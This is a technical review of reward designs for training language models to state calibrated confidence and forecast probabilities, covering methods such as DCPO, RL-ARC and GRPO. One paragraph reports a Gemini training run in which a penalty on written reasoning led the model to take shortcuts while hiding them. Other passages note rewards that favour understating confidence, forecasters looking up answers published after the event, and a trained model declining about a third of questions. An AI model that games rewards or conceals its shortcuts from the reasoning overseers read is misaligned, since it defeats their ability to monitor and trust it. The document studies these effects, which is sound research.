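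DCPO's main advantage over RLCR is accuracy. It scored 4.3 points higher on average, about the same as correctness-only training without a stated confidence (60.4%). On the hardest problems, its confidence also better separated correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.91 versus 0.82 on AIME 2024 and 0.95 versus 0.62 on AIME 2025. On the three programming benchmarks, DCPO was again about as accurate as correctness-only training.

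Ma and colleagues removed DCPO's changes one at a time to find out which mattered. Without the separation, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This is the most direct evidence that separating the rewards helps. But an ECE of 0.258 is much worse than RLCR's, so the combined version of DCPO's reward may be a poor one. A cleaner test would separate the two parts of the RLCR reward and change nothing else.

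They also varied how much the group's accuracy counted in the target:

| Weight on the group's accuracy | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 1 | 60.5% | 0.209 |

With a weight of 1, absolute error is a reasonable reward, because all eight responses have the same target and the model earns the most reward by stating it. Yet ECE was highest at this weight. It was 0.43 on AIME 2025, compared with 0.04 on MATH-500, so what the model had learned about the difficulty of its training questions seems to have transferred badly to much harder ones.

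### Changing the weight during training

A developer can also keep a single combined reward and raise the calibration weight as the model improves. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* does this, raising the weight from 0.8 to 1.2 over the training run. It measures confidence by how much the model's sampled answers agree in meaning. A correct response earns 1 plus the weight times the share of the other responses that agree with it, and a wrong response earns the weight times the share that disagree with it.

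A weight of 1 is a threshold here too. Suppose the model has a chance p of being right on a question and all its right answers agree. With weight k, a right answer earns 1 + kp on average, while a wrong answer unlike all the others earns k. The wrong answer earns more when p is below 1 − 1/k, which is the same condition as for giving up under the Brier reward. At the final weight of 1.2, this happens on questions the model gets right less than about 17% of the time. Because the weight starts below 1, the reward never favours wrong answers early in training, when most questions may be in that range.

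With the calibration reward alone, a Llama 3.1 model's accuracy on HotpotQA questions fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 training examples. With both rewards and the rising weight, its accuracy reached 27% and its ECE was 0.10, compared with 31% and 0.26 for correctness-only training. Averaged over four datasets, accuracy was within two percentage points of correctness-only training for all three models in the study.

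The schedule made little difference to calibration. In a comparison using Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell from about 0.30 to 0.115 when the weight followed the original S-shaped curve, to 0.118 when it was constant, and to 0.125 when it increased steadily. But the comparison covered only ECE, and the main reason to start with a low weight is to protect accuracy.

### A second confidence for the reasoning

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) also keep a single reward, but ask the model for two confidences, one in its answer and one in its reasoning. They start from the RLCR reward. If the answer is right, they subtract 0.4 times the squared difference between the two confidences. If it is wrong, they subtract 0.15 times the square of the confidence in the reasoning. They want the model to be confident in an answer only when it is also confident in the reasoning behind it.

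The next table gives average results on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, RL-ARC | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Llama-8B (trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs) | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The Llama model lost more than seven points of accuracy with RLCR, further evidence that a weight of 1 can reduce accuracy. RL-ARC recovered more than half of that loss. It isn't clear why, because the new terms hardly change the incentive to answer correctly. On a question with a 10% chance of success, raising that chance by one percentage point adds about 0.0019 to the expected reward under RL-ARC and 0.0020 under RLCR.

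Some of the improvement in accuracy may be due to chance. The averages count every set equally, and three of the six have 40 problems or fewer. When Lee and Lee tried six combinations of the two new weights on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy ranged from 54.1% to 57.6%, and two of the combinations did worse than RLCR.

A simpler explanation for the improvement in calibration is that the extra penalties reward reporting less confidence than the model has. A model that believes its answer has a 70% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating about 67% for the answer and 58% for the reasoning. Lowering confidence this way makes an overconfident model look better calibrated, even if it has learned nothing new about which answers are right.

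Lee and Lee checked this by randomly swapping the model's stated confidences between questions, which keeps the overall mix of confidences but destroys any link with particular answers. On mathematics, ECE was 0.22 for RLCR, 0.18 for RL-ARC, and 0.19 for RL-ARC with swapped confidences, so most of the improvement over RLCR came from the overall mix. On unfamiliar questions, the figures were 0.20, 0.16 and 0.19, so the link with particular answers mattered more there.

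The reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, not on whether the reasoning is sound. Lee and Lee had a language model judge the reasoning and found that RL-ARC reduced the number of right answers with faulty reasoning more than RLCR did. They acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes. The judge also assessed reasoning partly by whether it supported the correct answer, so this measure isn't independent of accuracy.

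### What separate rewards don't separate

Masking controls which tokens a reward acts on, but the same weights produce all the tokens, so an update that makes the model more cautious when it states a confidence can also change how it answers. Some of the results above suggest this happens. DCPO uses the group's accuracy only in the confidence reward, but leaving it out lowered answer accuracy by about two points. Llama 3.1 also lost 1.7 points on TriviaQA after Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained only its confidence. Both differences are small enough that chance could have contributed to them.

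*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* reports a larger change from training three models with the Rewarding Doubt method on HotpotQA without supplying any paragraphs. After training, the Mistral model declined to answer 34.5% of HotpotQA questions and 27.6% of the questions in another set, NQ-Open, although training had never rewarded it for declining. Its accuracy on NQ-Open was 19%, compared with 42% for the untrained model. Some of that gap may come from the different prompt, since the untrained model did not have to state a confidence. The Qwen model's accuracy on NQ-Open hardly changed.

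A developer can prevent such side effects by keeping the weights that produce the answer fixed. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. If a developer switched these on only when the model states its confidence, its answers would stay the same. A separate classifier would also leave the answers unchanged, but it takes more compute to run.

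Separating the rewards also limits what the model can learn from the calibration reward. In DCPO, only the correctness reward trains the reasoning, and the confidence comes straight after the answer. The model therefore gets no extra reward for writing down a doubt that would help it choose a better confidence. RLCR does reward this, because its calibration reward also trains the model's discussion of its uncertainty. A compromise would be to put that discussion after the answer and train it with the calibration reward, while training the reasoning before the answer with only the correctness reward.

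However, a reward applied to the model's reasoning can have unwanted effects. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then wrote about its shortcuts less often, but took them without saying so more often. The penalty was not a calibration reward, but the result is a reason to check that a model trained to discuss its doubts isn't just learning to write whatever earns the most reward.

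## Forecasting real events, where the algorithm rescales the reward

When a model forecasts an election or a football match, its whole answer is a probability. It can't get a higher reward by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong, so the trainer doesn't need a correctness reward. In theory, any positive multiple of a proper scoring rule is enough to reward honest forecasts. In practice, the result depends on how the training algorithm rescales the reward.

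GRPO usually divides the reward by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any multiplier, so doubling the whole reward changes nothing. When events are uncertain, the division also turns a proper scoring rule into a reward for certainty, which is more harmful.

### How the division rewards certainty

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half the responses in a group say 70% while the other half say 90%. They all forecast the same event, so they share one outcome. If the event happens, the Brier rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, which puts the honest report 0.04 below the group's average. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.81, which puts the honest report 0.16 above. On average, the honest report comes out ahead by

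0.3 × 0.16 − 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.02.

The standard deviation is 0.04 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. After the division, the honest report scores −1 when the event happens and +1 when it doesn't, which averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The honest report loses more often than it wins, but its wins are larger than its losses, and the division removes that difference in size.

The general case works the same way. Let the reports in a group average q, with a small standard deviation s, and take a response whose report is higher than q by a small amount d. If the event happens, this response earns about 2(1 − q)d more than the average. If it doesn't, the response earns about 2qd less. For an event with probability p, the average push towards higher reports is

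p·2(1 − q)d − (1 − p)·2qd = 2(p − q)d.

This is zero when q = p, so training stops at the truth. The standard deviation of the rewards is about 2(1 − q)s if the event happens and 2qs if it doesn't. Dividing by it leaves

p·d/s − (1 − p)·d/s = (2p − 1)d/s.

The current report q has dropped out, so nothing stops the push at the truth. For an event with a 70% chance, the two pushes are:

| Average report | Without division (multiples of d) | With division (multiples of d/s) |
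|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 70% | 0 | +0.4 |
| 90% | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 99% | −0.58 | +0.4 |

With division, reports rise until they reach the top of the scale. If the chance is below 50%, they fall to the bottom.

GRPO's rescaling causes harm because it divides rewards by one number when the event happens and by another when it doesn't, whereas dividing every reward by the same number would be harmless. Increasing k doesn't fix the mismatch, because k cancels in the division. A steeper scoring rule doesn't fix it either. Under the log score, the slopes are 1/q and 1/(1 − q) instead of 2(1 − q) and 2q, and they cancel in the same way. Question answering should be less affected, since a group often contains both right and wrong answers, and then one divisor applies to both.

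### Four algorithms on the same task

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compared standard GRPO with three algorithms that don't divide by the group's standard deviation: GRPO with only that step removed, RLOO and PPO. All four used the log score.

In the first test, Bereket and Leskovec created 10,000 artificial yes/no questions in 20 categories and gave each category its own chance of "yes", drawn evenly from 0% to 100%. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable numbers that produced a probability between 1% and 99% for each category. In the second test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The outcomes came from a large laboratory experiment with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and the test genes were not in the training data.

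| Algorithm | Artificial, ECE | Artificial, AUROC | Gene experiment, ECE | Gene experiment, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

In the artificial test, the model trained with standard GRPO learned to report 99% for every category with a chance above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Chances drawn evenly from 50% to 100% average 75%, so the formula predicts an error of about 0.24, which is what Bereket and Leskovec measured.

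Accuracy would not have revealed the problem. If any probability above 50% counts as a "yes", all four algorithms were right 75% of the time in the artificial test and 67% or 68% of the time in the gene experiment. The AUROC did fall, because a forecaster who reports only 1% and 99% no longer separates a 60% case from a 95% case.

The harm may not appear at the start of training. When a model's reports are spread evenly across the scale, the rewards vary equally whether the event happens or not, so the two divisors are the same. The bias appears as the reports gather on one side of 50%. In the gene experiment, the reward on validation questions began to fall early in the GRPO run. Bereket and Leskovec tested the model from late in training, when the other three were at their best, to see where GRPO was heading. A developer who stopped the run early would have had a less overconfident model.

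They trained only on the log score. For the Brier reward, they calculated the average push and found the same bias, as expected from the derivation above.

### What a KL penalty preserves

With a KL penalty of coefficient β and no rescaling of the reward, ideal training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then normalizes the probabilities so they sum to 1. The forecaster who paid for information chose between reports in much the same way.

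Take an event with a 60% chance and a starting model that says 90% four times in five and 60% otherwise. The honest report has the smaller Brier penalty by 0.3² = 0.09 on average. With a reward of scale k, the odds of the honest report rise from 1 to 4 to

0.25 × exp(0.09k/β).

| k/β | Share of honest (60%) reports | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 84% |
| 1 | 21% | 84% |
| 10 | 38% | 79% |
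| 20 | 60% | 72% |
| 50 | 96% | 61% |

Every row shows the result of completed training on a strictly proper reward, so more training wouldn't improve the top rows. The shape of the rule also matters, since under the log score the honest report's advantage is 0.31 instead of 0.09, and its share at k/β = 10 is 85%.

Small misstatements persist under much stronger rewards than large ones do, because the advantage of honest reporting under the Brier score shrinks with the square of the error. If the starting model said 70% instead of 90% four times in five, the share of honest reports would be 29% at k/β = 50, and reaching 96% would take a ratio of 450. A penalty too weak to preserve much gross overconfidence can still preserve an error of ten percentage points.

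Raising k has this effect only if the algorithm doesn't rescale the reward before applying the KL penalty. Standard GRPO applies the penalty as a separate term after dividing the rewards, so a larger k cancels out as before, and the developer can weaken the penalty only by lowering β. If the developer instead subtracts the penalty from the reward before the division, k matters again.

Some developers avoid the issue by leaving the penalty out, as Damani and colleagues did with RLCR. Others measure the penalty from a recent version of the model instead of the original, which limits how fast the model changes without permanently tying it to its original behavior.

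### Stronger rewards amplify grading errors

The exponential formula applies to whatever reward the program computes, including a mistaken one. Suppose a faulty grader records half of the non-events as events, so that something with a 60% chance appears to happen 80% of the time. A report of 90% then has an average penalty 0.03 smaller than a report of 60% (0.04 − 0.01). At k/β = 1, the share of 90% reports rises only from 80% to 80.5%. At k/β = 50, it rises to 95%, so the same strong reward that nearly eliminated overconfidence under correct grading now increases it.

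Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) note in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that training with a KL penalty amounts to a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that reading, setting k to 10 is like counting the same evidence ten times, which makes sense only if the evidence is very reliable.

Their own experiment shows how reliability can vary with the questions. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding each solution with another model's estimate of the chance that it was right. They used GRPO without division, so that an estimate of 0.8 meant the same thing on every problem. Training on the full set raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key. A random reward produced almost no improvement.

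Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained only on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed. The judge's estimates averaged 28%, but only 17% of the solutions were right. Accuracy rose to 74.1% with the judge, compared with 75.3% with the answer key. That difference is small enough to be chance, and they didn't vary the strength of the reward, so the experiment shows the grading error more clearly than its effect on accuracy.

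### Learning from what actually happened

For real events, changing k doesn't make the advantage of honest reports easier to detect, because it scales the advantage and the noise from the outcomes equally. In the earlier example of an event with a 70% chance, reporting 70% earns 0.04 more per question on average than reporting 90%. On any one question, though, the difference is either −0.08 or +0.32, depending on the outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.18. A trainer would need about 84 comparable questions before the average difference was twice its standard error. Sampling more responses to the same question doesn't reduce this noise, because they all share one outcome, so the trainer needs more questions.

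Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and stated a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier penalty, or −1 if the program couldn't extract a probability from the response. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because when questions were repeated it learned what had happened instead of how to forecast.

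With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share fell to 7.9%. Many of the standard GRPO forecasts were exactly 0 or 1, and one response gave a probability of 1 "unless I'm missing something". Extreme forecasts aren't necessarily wrong, since some bets are close to settled, but forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 on open questions fit the drift that Bereket and Leskovec found.

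Removing the division caused some responses to switch between English and Chinese or break off in the middle of words. For a larger run with about 100,000 extra computer-generated questions, Turtel and colleagues added penalties for foreign-language passages, nonsense and missing explanations. These faults became less common, and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme. They point out that leaving out the division is safer with the Brier score, which is bounded, than with an unbounded score, where a single response could dominate an update.

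They tested the models on 1,265 later questions. A constant forecast of 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1, without this training | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax algorithm also subtracts a baseline without dividing. Its gap with GRPO without division is well within the margin of error, and combining seven forecasts gave ReMax an advantage. Both clearly improved on the starting model, but neither came close to the market. In simulated betting, they still made $52 and $54 on bets costing about $430. Nearly all of ReMax's profit came from questions where the market was almost evenly split.

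### Replacing the outcome with a probability

Another way to reduce the noise is to reward the model for matching an estimate of the probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) tested this idea on school mathematics problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. One version scored the model's number against the correct answer. The other treated the correct answer as a percentage chance, drew a random yes or no with that probability, and scored the model's number against the result. After 512 examples, the first model was right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A third model, rewarded only for using the right format, was right about 67% of the time, so scoring against random outcomes had not improved the second model's accuracy beyond what the format reward achieved.

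Levy blamed the noise, but he had used GRPO with the division, which keeps training from settling on a report of 60% even when 60% is correct. In a note from October 2026, he regrets this and says it weakens his results on training from outcomes. The division matters much less when the target is a probability, because the reward for each report is then fixed, and dividing by a positive number can't change which report gets the highest reward.

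For real events, Levy used Polymarket prices as the targets. He trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 512 heavily traded questions, with a short news summary for each. Training reduced their average log penalty, measured against the market's probabilities, from 1.0–1.7 to 0.3–0.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received the same summaries but no such training, had a penalty of 0.62. Larger models were not consistently better after training, and Levy suspects that the summaries limited performance. The models repeated the summaries' mistakes, and one faulty summary led a model to forecast 100% for an event with a market probability below 1%.

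When Levy instead trained models on actual outcomes and let them consult old versions of Wikipedia articles, they ended up reporting 50% for every question. The division doesn't easily explain that result, since it should push reports towards 0% or 100%. Noise and too little training are more plausible causes.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, had similar results when they trained a model to predict win probabilities during American football games. Rewarding the model based on the game's actual outcome failed, so they replaced the outcome with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. They also stopped the reward from changing the model's written reasoning. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model matched the calibration of the betting market. However, a simple table-based estimator had the same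 Brier score and needed far less compute.

This limits any training on estimated probabilities. A model rewarded for matching market prices has no incentive to correct the market's errors. Bereket and Leskovec add that good estimates often don't exist in advance, as with a new scientific experiment.

### Searching for information and waiting for the result

In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), the model searches the web before it forecasts. The reward is 1 minus the Brier penalty, and the added 1 has no effect because GRPO subtracts the group's average. The paper gives three reasons for using the Brier penalty: it is strictly proper, it is bounded, which keeps the updates from becoming too noisy, and earlier work used it. Training used about 2,100 questions, with eight responses to each, and a model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time.

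A model with search can look up the answer instead of forecasting it. If the search returns a page published after the event, the Brier reward favours finding that page and reporting near-certainty, which would be useless for events that haven't happened yet. *Do Your Own Research* therefore blocks prediction-market sites, removes pages and lines dated after the question, and has a second language model check what remains.

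*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Its system generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's responses, and calculates the rewards when the events resolve. The paper reports that forecasts improved over time. Having many questions helps with the noise, but the model can't learn from a forecast until the outcome is known.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement in calibration requires reinforcement learning. A developer could leave the model unchanged and fit a formula that corrects its forecasts afterwards. The formula could correct forecasts that are consistently too high or too low, but it couldn't teach the model to look for better evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) calls for a comparison of the two approaches with the same data, model and computing budget.

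### Rewarding "correct minus stated probability"

Some recent models don't write their probabilities. They receive a question with a list of options and return a probability for each in one step, without producing any text. A trainer can still use reinforcement learning by sampling an option according to those probabilities and rewarding the model with

1 − (the option's probability) if the option is right, and 0 − (the option's probability) if it is wrong.

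Suppose a model gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, and the true chance of "yes" is 70%. When the program samples "yes", the average reward is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. When it samples "no", the average reward is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Training therefore makes "no" more likely, and both averages reach zero when the model gives "yes" 70%. With a reward of 1 for a right option and 0 for a wrong one, "yes" would always earn more on average, and its probability would rise to 100%.

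Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give a short proof that this reward leads to the same average update as the Brier score. Let pₐ be the probability of option a, and let cₐ be 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, multiplies each reward by the gradient of ln pₐ. Averaged over the sampled options, the update is

Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½∇Σ (pₐ − cₐ)².

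The first step uses the identity pₐ∇ln pₐ = ∇pₐ. The final sum is the original Brier score, which adds the squared errors of all the options, so the average update is half the gradient of that score. For a yes/no event, half the original score is exactly the single-event score (q − y)².

The proof requires the program to treat the subtracted probability as a fixed number when it calculates the update. If the model could also raise its reward by lowering that number, honesty would no longer be best. For an event with a 70% chance, the average reward is highest when the model assigns "yes" a probability of 60%. The rule therefore isn't proper in the ordinary sense and works only with this way of updating.

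Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, used this reward with 32 sampled options per question. They subtracted the group's average but didn't divide by the standard deviation. They explain that with two options, dividing would make the rewards depend only on which option did better and how often the program sampled each, not on how far the probability was from the outcome.

### Supervised training or reinforcement learning

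If the trainer knows the right option, it can train the model directly on the Brier or log score of its probabilities, as in the X-ray experiments. Antunes and colleagues chose this method for a model that sends court documents to the right office, because it has the same best solution as reinforcement learning without the sampling noise. They would use reinforcement learning if the trainer learned only whether the chosen office was right.

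Gan and colleagues compared the methods directly. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps on classification, reasoning and other questions with listed options. The first 200 steps were supervised in both cases. After that, one version continued with the sum of the log and Brier scores, while the other used only the reward for sampled options. The results are averages of three runs on 10,027 test questions:

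| Measure | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| ECE | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.795 | 0.793 |
| Firm answers to unanswerable questions | 17.5% | 21.6% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The version trained with reinforcement learning had the lower ECE in all three pairs of runs, but it more often gave a firm answer when the question lacked the necessary evidence.

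The better ECE may have little to do with reinforcement learning. The supervised version also trained on the log score, whereas the reinforcement learning version followed only the Brier gradient after step 200. When Gan and colleagues trained on the log score alone, the ECE rose to 0.104. A supervised version trained only on the Brier score might therefore have done as well as reinforcement learning, but they didn't test one. The model also processes each question eight times before giving its final probabilities, and averaging the probabilities from all eight passes reduced the supervised version's ECE to 0.044.

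The difference is larger when reinforcement learning rewards only correct decisions. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found that this made models extremely overconfident. Supervised training produced much better calibration but improved performance less. The researchers explain that a model's reasoning has already determined the decision by the time the model writes it, so the probability of the decision's words carries no information about the model's confidence. Adjusting those probabilities directly during reinforcement learning preserved accuracy and reduced the ECE by up to nine percentage points.

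Once an event has resolved, the trainer can score every probability the model might have reported, not only the one it sampled, which makes direct supervision of the final number possible. The searches and reasoning before it are harder to train this way because nobody can supply the right search or argument for each question, so reinforcement learning is still clearly useful for those steps.
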